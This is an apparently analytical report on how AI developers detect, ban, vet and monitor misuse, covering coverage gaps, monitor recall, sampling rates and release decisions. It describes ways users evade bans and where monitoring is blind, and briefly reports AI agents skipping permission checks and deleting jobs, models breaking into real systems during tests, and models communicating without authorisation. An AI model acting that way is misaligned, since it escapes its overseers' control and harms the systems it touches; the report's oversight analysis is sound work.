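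OpenAI said the account had not met its threshold for referral to police. It also argued that referring users too often could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. This is a real harm, and police visits can do worse than cause distress. But the ban also had a drawback, because it ended the conversations OpenAI could observe on that account and put no one else in a position to watch the user. *OpenAI pledges to improve safety measures following B.C. shooting* (Shankar, 2026) reported that the shooter also had a second account. OpenAI's system for catching repeat offenders missed it, and the company found it only after the shooter's name became public.

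In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had made its referral criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer had to mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use.

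OpenAI had started working with experts on the criteria before the shooting, several months before the letter. It apparently did not apply the new criteria to accounts it had already banned, or it would have found this one. A company that lowers its referral threshold should therefore recheck its most serious old cases if it still has the records.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not give the countries involved, the number of arrests or any figure for an earlier quarter. One case that OpenAI cited as a success remains in dispute. Police in Brazil arrested a farmer whom they accused of using ChatGPT to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil.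 The man spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

Because of that objection, a referral process should give the police both sides of the conversation. A violent message can mean something different if the user was continuing a story the model had begun. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027. To show whether the new threshold is right, the reports would need to cover referrals that turned out to be needless as well as attacks the company failed to anticipate.

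An imminence test also fits shootings better than the slow weapons projects that safety frameworks cover. Someone still learning to grow a pathogen may be a year from hurting anyone. A developer that counts on the police to stop such a person needs a separate test, based on how severe the harm would be and how far the project has progressed.

### What a ban cannot undo

Anthropic's September 2026 report gives a clear example from Mali of work that outlasted a ban. One subscriber, probably a consultant in the capital, Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform called Lakana 360 for the state intelligence service. The platform covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks.

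The system collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, and infer secret meetings. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had Claude remove the warrant check from the component that writes a dossier on any chosen phone number. That component keeps its data indefinitely.

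Anthropic banned the consultant, which interrupted further design work. Claude had done the work of an engineering team, but the finished platform runs on the customer's own computers and uses local AI models, so it could keep spying on people after the ban. Only blocking the consultant's work during development could have prevented this.

The weapons group in northern Yemen had made less progress but also kept what it had made. Besides the guided rocket, it was working on a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, one doing research and one reviewing the code. When the rocket test apparently failed, they returned within hours to find out why.

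Anthropic's ban took that help away before the group had a working rocket. This probably slowed the programme, though outsiders cannot know by how much. The group can still test designs with its offline toolkit, which does not need commercial engineering software either.

Stolen access is a different problem because the account belongs to a victim. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI keys (passwords that let software use a model) from organisations they had broken into. In the three-week case mentioned earlier, they used one of these keys to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity platform and continue an attack on a non-profit. The organisation whose key was stolen paid for the computing, and the activity appeared under its name.

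When a customer's key is stolen, it is better to cancel the key and help the customer issue a new one than to ban the account. A ban would cut off an innocent customer, and the thieves could move to another key. But someone has to notice that the customer's traffic has changed, and attackers can make the change hard to see. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, using a tool the hacktivist had written to find exposed keys and rotate among them. This mixed the attacks with the owners' ordinary traffic.

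### How banned users come back

Banned users can buy access from a reseller. Resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, then pass many customers' requests through them. The developer sees the reseller's accounts but may never learn who sent a particular request.

The largest networks in Anthropic's report served Chinese AI companies that wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers. One network that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba had nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Banning a shared account can therefore interrupt several operations at once, but it has little effect on any of them if replacement accounts are ready.

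How much a ban achieves depends on how quickly the developer finds the user again. Suppose it takes 20 days to notice a returning user, who then needs three days to set up new accounts. The user has access for 20 days out of every 23, or 87% of the time. In general, if detection takes *d* days and returning takes *r* days, the user has access for a share

*d* / (*d* + *r*)

of the time. Cutting detection to two days would reduce the share to 40%. Leaving detection at 20 days but making it take just as long to return would reduce it to 50%. The operator of the biology platform described earlier returned within days, so *r* was small, and only very fast detection would have kept that operator out for long.

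Identity checks increase *r*, but criminals can already defeat some of them. One Russian-speaking group sent people to fake verification pages that relayed everything to the real service. The victims completed a genuine identity check, and the group took over the verified session. An AI company's check could fail in the same way, so the company should look for signs after verification that someone else is using the account.

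Users can also move to another provider. Researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Fable 5 but gave up when its safeguards spoiled the results. They switched to an older Claude model and another US company's model because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. A developer of air-defence targeting software in China had connected the software to a model on an internal network, where no outside company could switch the model off.

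AI companies can make it harder for banned users to switch providers by sharing information. OpenAI warned Anthropic about a user who kept returning to its platform, and Anthropic then found and removed a Kenyan operation that was writing fake grassroots posts in batches of 50.

### Giving access only to vetted users

If bans come too late and hostile users return, a developer can instead withhold a capability until a user has shown that they should have it. Trusted access programmes do this for work that the ordinary safeguards would block.

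Anthropic described its exemption programme in May 2025. The programme is open only to organisations that already have a relationship with the company. Anthropic checks that the organisation is legitimate, takes basic security measures and has followed the usage policy. It then exempts the organisation from certain classifier blocks, so that a vaccine laboratory, for example, can get answers that other customers cannot. The exemption covers only the approved kind of work. Anthropic continues to monitor for violations and can turn the classifiers back on if it sees signs of misuse or if the organisation goes beyond its exemption.

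Developers can also limit access to a whole model. Anthropic does not offer its Mythos models to the general public. It has found no attempts to copy their abilities through mass querying, although it caught seven Chinese companies doing this to its public models. OpenAI's and Google's frameworks also allow for vetting users in both cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic has welcomed similar steps by other developers for their strongest biology models.

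Vetting is probably easier in cybersecurity than in biology, because a developer can sometimes check a user's purpose directly. A security tester can show a contract with the company whose systems they plan to attack, or prove that they control its website, but a virologist has no equivalent proof that an experiment is meant for a vaccine. Checking for a contract or control of the website might have exposed the hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign, who told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms.

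Monitoring becomes more important after a developer vets a user, such as a laboratory, and exempts it from blocking classifiers, because detection is then the main safeguard left if the user turns out to be hostile. A zero data retention agreement would also remove most of the developer's ability to detect misuse, leaving it to rely almost entirely on its vetting.

### Why Anthropic wants vetting for biology

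Anthropic begins its argument with the fact that the same experiment can help develop a cure or a weapon. Botulinum toxin, which several countries studied as a weapon, now treats migraines. Skilled users can disguise dangerous work as medicine, and some may not know the work's real purpose. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

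If the researchers could not tell, a classifier could not tell from their questions either. The questions lack the necessary information, so a better classifier would not solve the problem. A classifier can either block the whole subject and lose the medical benefits, or allow it and help some weapons programmes. This is why Anthropic would offer frontier biological capabilities only to trusted users.

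The five biological cases make the first part of this argument convincing for expert work. It is weaker for novices, who need help with known weapons and whose requests are easier to recognise. Anthropic itself still wants classifiers for the most dangerous content, alongside vetting.

Vetting cannot reveal a user's intent. Biopreparat's scientists would have held real posts and given honest descriptions of what they thought was defensive work. Vetting can still reduce the number of people with access, exclude institutions that raise concern, and ensure the company knows whom to report. People who use their own names and could lose their careers also have more reason to behave. Vetting is therefore worth doing because it makes misuse less likely, even though it does not make misuse easy to recognise.

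### Who loses from vetting

Strict criteria exclude many people who would do no harm. An applicant to Anthropic's 2025 programme needed an existing relationship with the company and a record of compliance, which a large drug company can easily have but a new start-up, an independent researcher or a student may not. A developer could reduce the problem by letting universities vouch for their staff, or by offering limited access first and extending it as the user builds a record. Both options take staff time, and a university that approves everyone would weaken the check.

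Vetting also reduces users' privacy. They may have to hand over identity documents, describe unpublished research, and accept that the company will keep and sometimes read their conversations. A drug company may worry about exposing trade secrets, and a scientist in a repressive country may worry that the government will learn what they asked. It would help to store the documents separately from the conversations and delete the documents after the check, although the company must keep enough information to recognise the person if they return under another name.

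Access by country is harder to make fair. Anthropic doesn't serve some countries, so scientists there can't qualify however good their records are. Diseases such as bird flu cross borders, and people everywhere benefit if laboratories near an outbreak can study it well. Anthropic has reason to be cautious, since its cases included civilian research with links to military institutes. But a rule based on location treats vaccine researchers and weapons researchers alike, and it gives both a reason to use a reseller or a less guarded model. Joint projects with vetted institutions abroad might help some of these scientists, provided the partner institution takes responsibility for how they use the model.

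Finally, a hostile person may pass vetting. One hacker in Anthropic's report claimed to have earned bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had also broken into and extorted. Another hacker, in the Chinese-speaking group described earlier, had interned at a security company. Either might have looked like a good candidate for a cybersecurity programme. Limiting each user to the capabilities their stated project needs would reduce what such a person could do, and monitors could then look for requests outside the project.

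Honest vetted users can also lose control of their accounts. Anthropic found groups trying to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. One group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days in a failed attempt to access an unreleased Claude model. Vetted accounts are more valuable to attackers than ordinary ones because they have fewer safeguards, so the security of the laboratory holding the account matters as much as the honesty of its staff.

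## Checking that the safeguards are running and effective

A safeguard can pass every test before release and still not run on part of a company's traffic. Anyone verifying a developer's claims therefore has to confirm that the safeguards are running everywhere people use the model, and measure how well they work. The contractor traffic that ran without Anthropic's biological classifiers shows that a gap can last a long time when nobody checks every route.

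### Eleven months without biological classifiers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released on 14 August, disclosed the failure. AI companies pay people to talk to their models and judge the answers, then train on this feedback. Anthropic found many of these people through outside vendors. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 of them had roughly 133 million exchanges with its models between May 2025 and April 2026, and the biological classifiers ran on none of this traffic. Someone had applied a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both blocking and the logging of flags, so reviewers received no alerts.

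Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The vendors were responsible for vetting the contractors, but many had no screening that could have stopped even the amateurs in Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with a vendor, for example as a red-teamer.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors had sent. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams using the same systems. Red-teaming exercises produced all but 62 of the other 440. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have served either harmless or harmful research, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased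 real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

That conclusion is probably right, since few people want to build such weapons, but the review is weaker evidence for it than it appears. Staff read only a sample of the red-teaming transcripts, so they could have missed a hostile contractor hired as a red-teamer. If 5 of the 378 transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about two-thirds of the time. Short conversations are not very reassuring either, because one person could have had many. The average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges, far more than the dozens of queries that Anthropic expects a weapons project to need. Counting suspicious messages by person would have been a better test than reviewing each conversation separately.

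The result also depends on how many harmful messages Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic could estimate this by hiding known examples among the transcripts and running the check again. Because Sonnet 5 checked what people wrote, it may also have missed harmful answers to innocent-sounding questions.

Anthropic could carry out this review only because it had kept the transcripts. It is now moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, according to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Under a 30-day limit on the contractor traffic, the company could have reviewed only about the last month of the eleven.

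The gap was still open in February 2026, when Anthropic published its first Risk Report and rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low". Anthropic had not considered the human feedback platforms a possible source of risk. In August it raised the February rating to "low" and said that discovering the gap suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", which should worry a reviewer more than the change of rating.

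### Safeguards that share a switch

Defence in depth works best when the safeguards fail at different times. Suppose blocking and logging each fail on 1% of days. If the failures are unrelated, both fail on one day in 10,000, but if a single setting controls both, they can fail together on one day in 100. The second safeguard then adds no protection when that setting is wrong.

Investigators who depended on classifier flags had no flags to investigate on the contractor platforms, and because vetting was weak, the company could not be sure who its users were either. A bug bounty would not have exposed this gap, because its participants attack the model through routes where the classifiers are working.

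Developers can reduce this risk by using separate controls for blocking and logging, so that an exemption from one leaves the other running. Each exemption should have an owner and an expiry date, after which the safeguard comes back on unless somebody renews the exemption.

Developers can also set an alarm that goes off when a classifier stops producing flags. Anthropic's later classifiers refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At that rate, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,500 flags, or roughly 200 a day. Contractors' conversations may differ from ordinary traffic, but a day with no flags would still have been a strong sign of a fault. The alarm has to run on a separate system, or the setting that stops the flags could stop the alarm too.

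### The Mythos Preview key

In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to a second problem on the same platforms. A flaw in a data collection platform had let a handful of contractors get an API key, which they used on models outside their job. One was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable models, which was running with no blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the access route the same day. The contractors did not obtain model weights or customer data.

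The ninety-minute response was fast, but the contractors had already been able to access Mythos Preview for about two weeks, more than 200 times as long. Finding the key a week earlier would have cut their total access time by about half, far more than the 45 minutes saved by halving the response time.

That month, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a group had been using Mythos Preview regularly through a vendor. The group reportedly combined a contractor's credentials with information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company. This may be the same incident, though the reported method differs.

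### Share of traffic covered

Coverage is the share of traffic on a route that a safeguard checks. To measure it, a reviewer needs a list of every route to the model, including apps, the API, partners' cloud platforms, customers with zero data retention, contractors, employees and outside evaluators. For each route, the reviewer compares the number of exchanges the safeguard checked with the number the model processed. The number processed should come from an independent source, such as billing or computing records. If both numbers come from the monitoring system, an unmonitored route will be missing from both, and coverage will look complete.

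A company-wide average can hide a serious gap. The contractors had about 400,000 exchanges a day, and a gap of that size would still leave coverage at 99.6% at the hypothetical company that handles 100 million conversations a day. Attackers look for unprotected routes, so a developer should report coverage separately for each route.

"Monitored" may also mean that the company checks only a sample. Anthropic's offline monitoring of its own staff's use of Claude shows how much the sampling rate can vary. This monitoring is mainly meant to detect a misbehaving model, but the sampling arithmetic is the same for detecting a hostile user. The last column below assumes random sampling.

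| Internal traffic | Share checked | Chance of checking at least one of 30 harmful exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | 100% | 100% |
| Actions that could have a significant effect, from the most common coding agents | 25% | More than 99.9% |
| Other answers with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 79% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 6% |
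| All remaining traffic | 0.02%, not consistently | 0.6% at most |

These are the chances that a monitor reads the harmful exchange, and the monitor might still fail to recognise it as harmful. A 5% sample can help detect a long harmful project, while a 0.2% sample is useful mainly for estimating how common a problem is.

Some internal AI use at Anthropic was neither logged nor covered by the offline monitors. One employee whose use was unmonitored in this way gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned about these agents from the damage. It believes the agent that deleted the jobs was trying to delete only its own, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

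The list of routes to the model needs to include evaluators' access, because evaluators often test models with the safeguards off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during such tests, after a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment gave the models internet access.

### Recall on planted cases

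Recall is hard to measure on real traffic, so testers can plant harmful requests in it from accounts that look ordinary and count how many the system catches. For each request, they should check that the guard blocked the answer, that a log entry exists and that an investigator received the alert. One planted request on the contractor platforms could have exposed the gap on the first day.

Testing only the first stage of a monitoring system can make the system look much better than it is. In Anthropic's internal monitoring, a second stage filters the first stage's flags before researchers read about 50 cases a week. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this filter reduced false alarms about 185-fold, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also threw out most of the real cases. If the first stage catches 90% of harmful exchanges and the second keeps 40% of those, only 36% reach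 a person. A filter may be unavoidable because harmful exchanges are so rare, but the figure to report is the combined rate for both stages.

Small tests can also overstate recall. A system with a true recall of 86% would still catch all 20 planted cases about 5% of the time. Supporting a claim of at least 95% recall with the same confidence requires about 60 cases without a miss.

The choice of test cases matters even more. If the team that trained the classifier also writes the tests, the tests will probably resemble the training examples. Outsiders should write some of them and include disguised projects, requests split across accounts, and several languages. The safeguards team should not know which accounts are planted, and the results should stay out of the training data. Even then, measured recall will probably be higher than recall against real attackers, because they can keep adapting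 for months.

Testers should repeat the exercise whenever the classifier changes. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier, it checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful content. A reviewer would want to see recall on the same cases before and after the change.

Adversarial testing can find faults that a fixed set of test cases misses. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None was as severe as those the company already knew about. This reflects well on Anthropic's knowledge of its own weaknesses, but it also means the company had not yet fixed the worst of them.

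### Time from misuse to detection

To measure the delay in detecting misuse, an investigator finds the first harmful request in a confirmed case and counts the days until somebody recognised the misuse. If the company has deleted the early records, the delay will seem shorter than it was.

The average delay also leaves out every operation that nobody has found. Suppose a monitor catches half of all operations within a week and never catches the rest. Its average delay is less than a week, even though half the attackers are still at work. A better monitor might have a longer average delay, because it would start finding operations that had been running for a year. The average is meaningful only alongside an estimate of recall.

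Developers should also record how each case came to light. The case of the Mythos Preview key was discovered through an outside tip, and that of the unmonitored agents through damage. According to thezvi, Anthropic noticed its models' break-ins during tests only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review past runs. If most serious cases are found through tips, damage and later reviews, the monitors are not catching what the safety framework relies on them to catch, even if the company reacts quickly.

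### Time from detection to action

A company might measure response time from when a classifier raises a flag, when a reviewer opens the case, or when an investigator confirms the misuse. Starting later shortens the reported time without removing the attacker's access any sooner. The measurement should therefore run from the first flag until the user has lost access on every known route. Reporting the intermediate times as well would show where cases are waiting.

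Someone may also see the evidence without understanding its importance. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar cites OpenAI's acknowledgement that an internal team saw the company's models communicating without authorisation as early as late May 2026, but did not escalate the significance of what it had seen. A log that began when senior staff recognised the problem would have left out that delay.

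Average response time is a poor measure because it can hide a long delay in a serious case. If a developer takes an hour to close each of 99 fake accounts and 60 days to act on one weapons case, its average is about 15 hours. The developer should report its slowest cases, grouped by severity. Reviewers can test the process by planting alerts, preferably including some at weekends and some on a partner's cloud.

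### Repeat offending after bans

The share of banned users who come back can mislead as a measure of whether bans work, because a company can count only the returning users it recognises. Suppose 300 of 1,000 banned users return. If the company recognises 60% of them, it will report a repeat rate of 18%. If its detection then worsens and it recognises only 30% of them, the reported rate will fall to 9%, and the company might conclude that its bans have become more effective.

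A company can test its bans by having testers get themselves banned and then try to return, recording how many succeed and how long they stay before being banned again. But testers will not use stolen identities or payment cards, so the test will overstate how well the bans keep criminals out.

Outside information provides a second check. When another developer or the police identify a hostile user, a company's investigators can see whether they had already banned that person but missed a later account. OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account this way. As with ban totals, counting operators is more informative than counting accounts.

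### Checks inside the company

Employees can examine settings and raw logs that outsiders normally don't see. Anthropic's policy commits it to regular internal reviews. Staff can report possible breaches anonymously to more than one recipient, and the board receives quarterly updates on these reports.

At least 200 employees must be able to read the full Risk Report. Until July 2026, the requirement covered all staff with regular clearance. A wide readership helps because an engineer on the contractor platforms may notice that the report omits those platforms. But this check is not dependable, since the gap stayed open for weeks after the February report. Somebody who does not manage the safeguards should be specifically assigned to find missing routes.

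Anthropic also tried using an AI model, Mythos 5, to review the draft section on misaligned models. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the section misrepresented or left out what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. It described the section as largely faithful but one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and criticised the complete redaction of one informative incident. A model can search far more internal material than a person in that time, which might make it useful for finding unmonitored routes. But Mythos 5 was assessing claims about itself and closely related models, so its approval is weak evidence, and its specific criticisms are more useful because people can check them.

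About once a year, Anthropic will hire an outside organisation to check that it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer does not assess outcomes, so Anthropic could publish every report on time and pass even if a classifier had been off for months.

### External reviewers

Anthropic's policy sets stricter terms for a full external review of a Risk Report. Reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company, and the people involved must have no close personal ties to its staff. They receive the report with almost nothing redacted and have 30 days to comment publicly. They assess whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. They can publish anything except confidential information.

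However, Anthropic has to arrange such a review only when a significantly redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Dangerous biological capabilities do not trigger this requirement. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also been able to demand a review, but it had not demanded one for the August report by the time that report came out.

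METR has reviewed parts of both reports. METR (2026) published its original and updated assessments of the February section on automated research, so readers can see how its view changed with the text. METR had good access. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

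METR had narrower access for the October review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could redact or veto the text but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future. Neither METR review covers the chapters on chemical and biological weapons, so neither is evidence that the safeguards against misuse work.

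Even a full review under the policy is limited because the reviewers start from a document the company wrote. An outsider could have agreed with every argument in the February report without learning that the contractor platforms existed. To find such a gap, reviewers need to ask for the list of routes, compare it with computing records, and send planted cases through routes they choose themselves.

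### Government institutes and safeguard evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have had much closer access to Anthropic's safeguards than most outside testers get. From the August report's account of the classifiers, thezvi inferred that the UK institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. Such testing is good evidence of how hard the classifiers are to break, but not of whether they are running on every route. Hiring a specialist evaluator to attack the model leaves the same gap unless the contract also covers routes, logs and response times.

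In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted guidance on managing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. The digital rights organisation CDT (2024) objected that the draft excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination, although these could affect misuse risk, and that it would overly favour technical solutions. Bias also matters when testing safeguards. If a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests in English but only 60% in another language, an attacker can translate the request. If it wrongly flags one group of scientists more often than others, the company will burden them unfairly and waste its reviewers' time. Evaluators should report both missed detections and false alarms by language and type of user.

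### What other developers have disclosed

Anthropic said it published its failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. When the report came out, The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Since Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI has acknowledged individual failures, including the second account it missed and the warning in late May that it did not escalate. Those admissions are useful, but they do not give coverage or sampling rates for each kind of traffic.

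This makes companies hard to compare. A developer that has disclosed no gaps may appear to have a better record than Anthropic only because it has not searched for any. A reviewer can ask that developer when it last compared its computing records with its monitoring logs, which routes the comparison covered, and how many exchanges it could not account for.

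## Deciding whether to release, restrict or withdraw a model

Red teams, monitors, investigators and bounty participants can only supply evidence, and a few people inside each company decide what to do with the model. They can usually choose something between releasing and withholding it, such as limiting the subjects it will discuss or who may use it. They may also have to revise their decision after release.

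### Who makes the case and who approves it

At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues then look for gaps and weak methods, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether the assessment is adequate and on any release plans that depend on it. Anthropic's policy requires them to promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. These two bodies normally hear about the decision afterwards, and must approve the report only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

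Anthropic may release a model between Risk Reports, but it must publish a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than any it has already analysed publicly. A smaller improvement does not require one, so a reviewer should check how old the safeguard evidence behind a release is.

Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee provides oversight. Google leaves the decision to an internal governance body.

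The executives who make these decisions also answer for their companies' revenue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that the government should be able to block commercial releases and internal deployments that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland (2026) supports this in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He expects disputed judgement calls no matter who decides, but would rather give the government this power than trust companies to weigh the risks of their own activities in the public interest.

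### When monitoring contradicts the case

After release, OpenAI must review its safeguards if it has reasonable evidence that one is not working, and Google's governance body must review material changes to a safety case. None of the three frameworks specifies a finding that would require the company to withdraw a model.

Anthropic's policy also allows the company to report a safeguard failure months after it happens. Only a more capable model triggers a separate analysis between Risk Reports, so the company generally reports a failure in the next Risk Report. The classifier gap on the contractor platforms ended in April 2026, but Anthropic did not publish its corrected risk rating until August.

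OpenAI has a stricter rule for its own research. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when the company's monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity.

A company could adopt a similar rule for released models. For example, if engineers have not fixed a universal jailbreak for biology within ten days, the model would stop answering biology questions until they do. Users can disguise a harmful purpose more easily than the topic of a question, so blocking the whole subject may work where a narrower classifier has failed. It would also disrupt customers much less than withdrawing the model.

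Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026 because of the government's export controls rather than its own framework. It considered the jailbreak minor, so without the controls it would probably have kept the model on sale while repairing the classifier. Better checks on users' nationality might have let it keep serving some customers.

### The options

The table runs from the most open option to the most closed.

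| Option | Prevention | Work left for detection |
|---|---|---|
| General release | Refusals and classifiers that block a narrow range of content | Jailbreaks, disguised projects and divided requests among all users |
| Release with a domain blocked | Refusal of almost every request on the subject | Ways around the block, and dangerous work in other subjects |
| Vetted users only | No access for anyone else | Hostile users who passed the vetting, and hijacked accounts |
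| Internal use only | No access for customers | Misuse by staff or contractors, stolen access, and unauthorised actions by the model |
| Withdrawal | No access for anyone | Past misuse, if the company kept the records |

A company can combine these options, for instance by blocking biology for the public and allowing it for vetted laboratories. It also has to consider its older models, because users can turn to one with weaker safeguards, as the bird flu researcher did.

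### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without knowing whether it needed ASL-3 protections. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on some tests related to weapons, and some outside red-teamers told Anthropic that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested. More testing might have settled the question, but Anthropic had been preparing the protections since its previous launch and could apply them immediately. If the model turned out not to need them, customers would have had a few requests refused unnecessarily.

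Anthropic relied mainly on prevention. It called the classifier guards central and used offline monitoring, the bounty and forum monitoring largely to find where the guards failed. At the time, it said it might return to ASL-2 protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was less dangerous than feared. Its current policy is to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, which it first adopted as a precaution.

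A year later, Anthropic went much further with Fable 5 and blocked almost all biology requests. The narrow safeguards on Opus 4 suited novices asking about known weapons, but not experts who disguise their work, and offline monitors would also struggle to detect those experts. Anthropic therefore relied very little on detection in biology, and the block greatly hindered honest biologists. Anthropic has since loosened the block but not removed it.

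### GPT-5.6's limited first release

OpenAI began with a limited release of GPT-5.6. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, a level at which its framework requires safeguards but not a gradual release.

Restricting access to a model helps prevent misuse while the restriction lasts, and it lets monitors work with real traffic. How much they learn depends on how common the misuse is. Suppose 10,000 people get access first. If one user in a thousand commits fraud, the group will include about ten fraudsters, enough to show whether the monitors notice them. If one user in a million is planning a catastrophic attack, the chance that the group includes such a person is only about 1%, and that person may wait for the general release anyway. A trial without incidents is therefore good evidence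 about false alarms and common crimes, but almost no evidence about the rare attacks that the frameworks exist to prevent.

### OpenAI's handling of Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. Anthropic had been similarly uncertain about Opus 4, but it had a set of protections ready and released the model. OpenAI's framework did not yet specify what protections a Critical model needed.

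OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. On 18 August, it reported that it had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Some Astra training continued under the stricter controls.

It is debatable whether this was enough under the framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards. The framework calls for a complete halt once a model has reached Critical. OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, so it did not clearly break the rule. But the framework doesn't cover cases where the company cannot rule out that a model is Critical, which leaves the company to choose how cautious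 to be when it has the most to lose from caution.

The August statement is now out of date, since OpenAI has concluded that Astra does meet the threshold and has released it.

OpenAI relied more on detection in August than Anthropic had in either of its releases, but mostly to monitor the model itself. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it covers, compared with about 1% for Anthropic's classifiers on customer traffic. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and staff then have another 30 minutes. An hour is fast for a misuse investigation, but an autonomous attack could do serious damage in that time.

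### Anthropic's pause on new releases

In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed two delays, which some news reports conflated. One postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and improve alignment. The other concerned misuse by customers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which did not yet meet the standard he thought more capable models required.

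Of the five decisions, this one relies most on prevention. Anthropic could have released the models and relied on its investigators, standing bounty and years of practice at banning accounts to limit the damage. It withheld the models because the part of the system that blocks answers was too weak. It did rely on monitoring for its own staff. The same passage describes how the company limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing the model and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

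It is sensible to tie the pause to the classifiers rather than to a date, but the passage gives no figure for the standard they have to reach. Outsiders will not be able to tell whether the next release meets that standard unless Anthropic publishes a figure, such as the hours of expert work needed to find a universal jailbreak.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

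### Weighing what rivals already allow

Marginal risk is the danger a release adds to the danger other models already pose. All three companies allow themselves to consider it, but under very different conditions.

Google lists the capabilities and safeguards of other public models among the factors in deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few protections, releasing its own probably adds little risk. The clause does not require Google to disclose when it uses this argument or to be more careful than the least careful developer.

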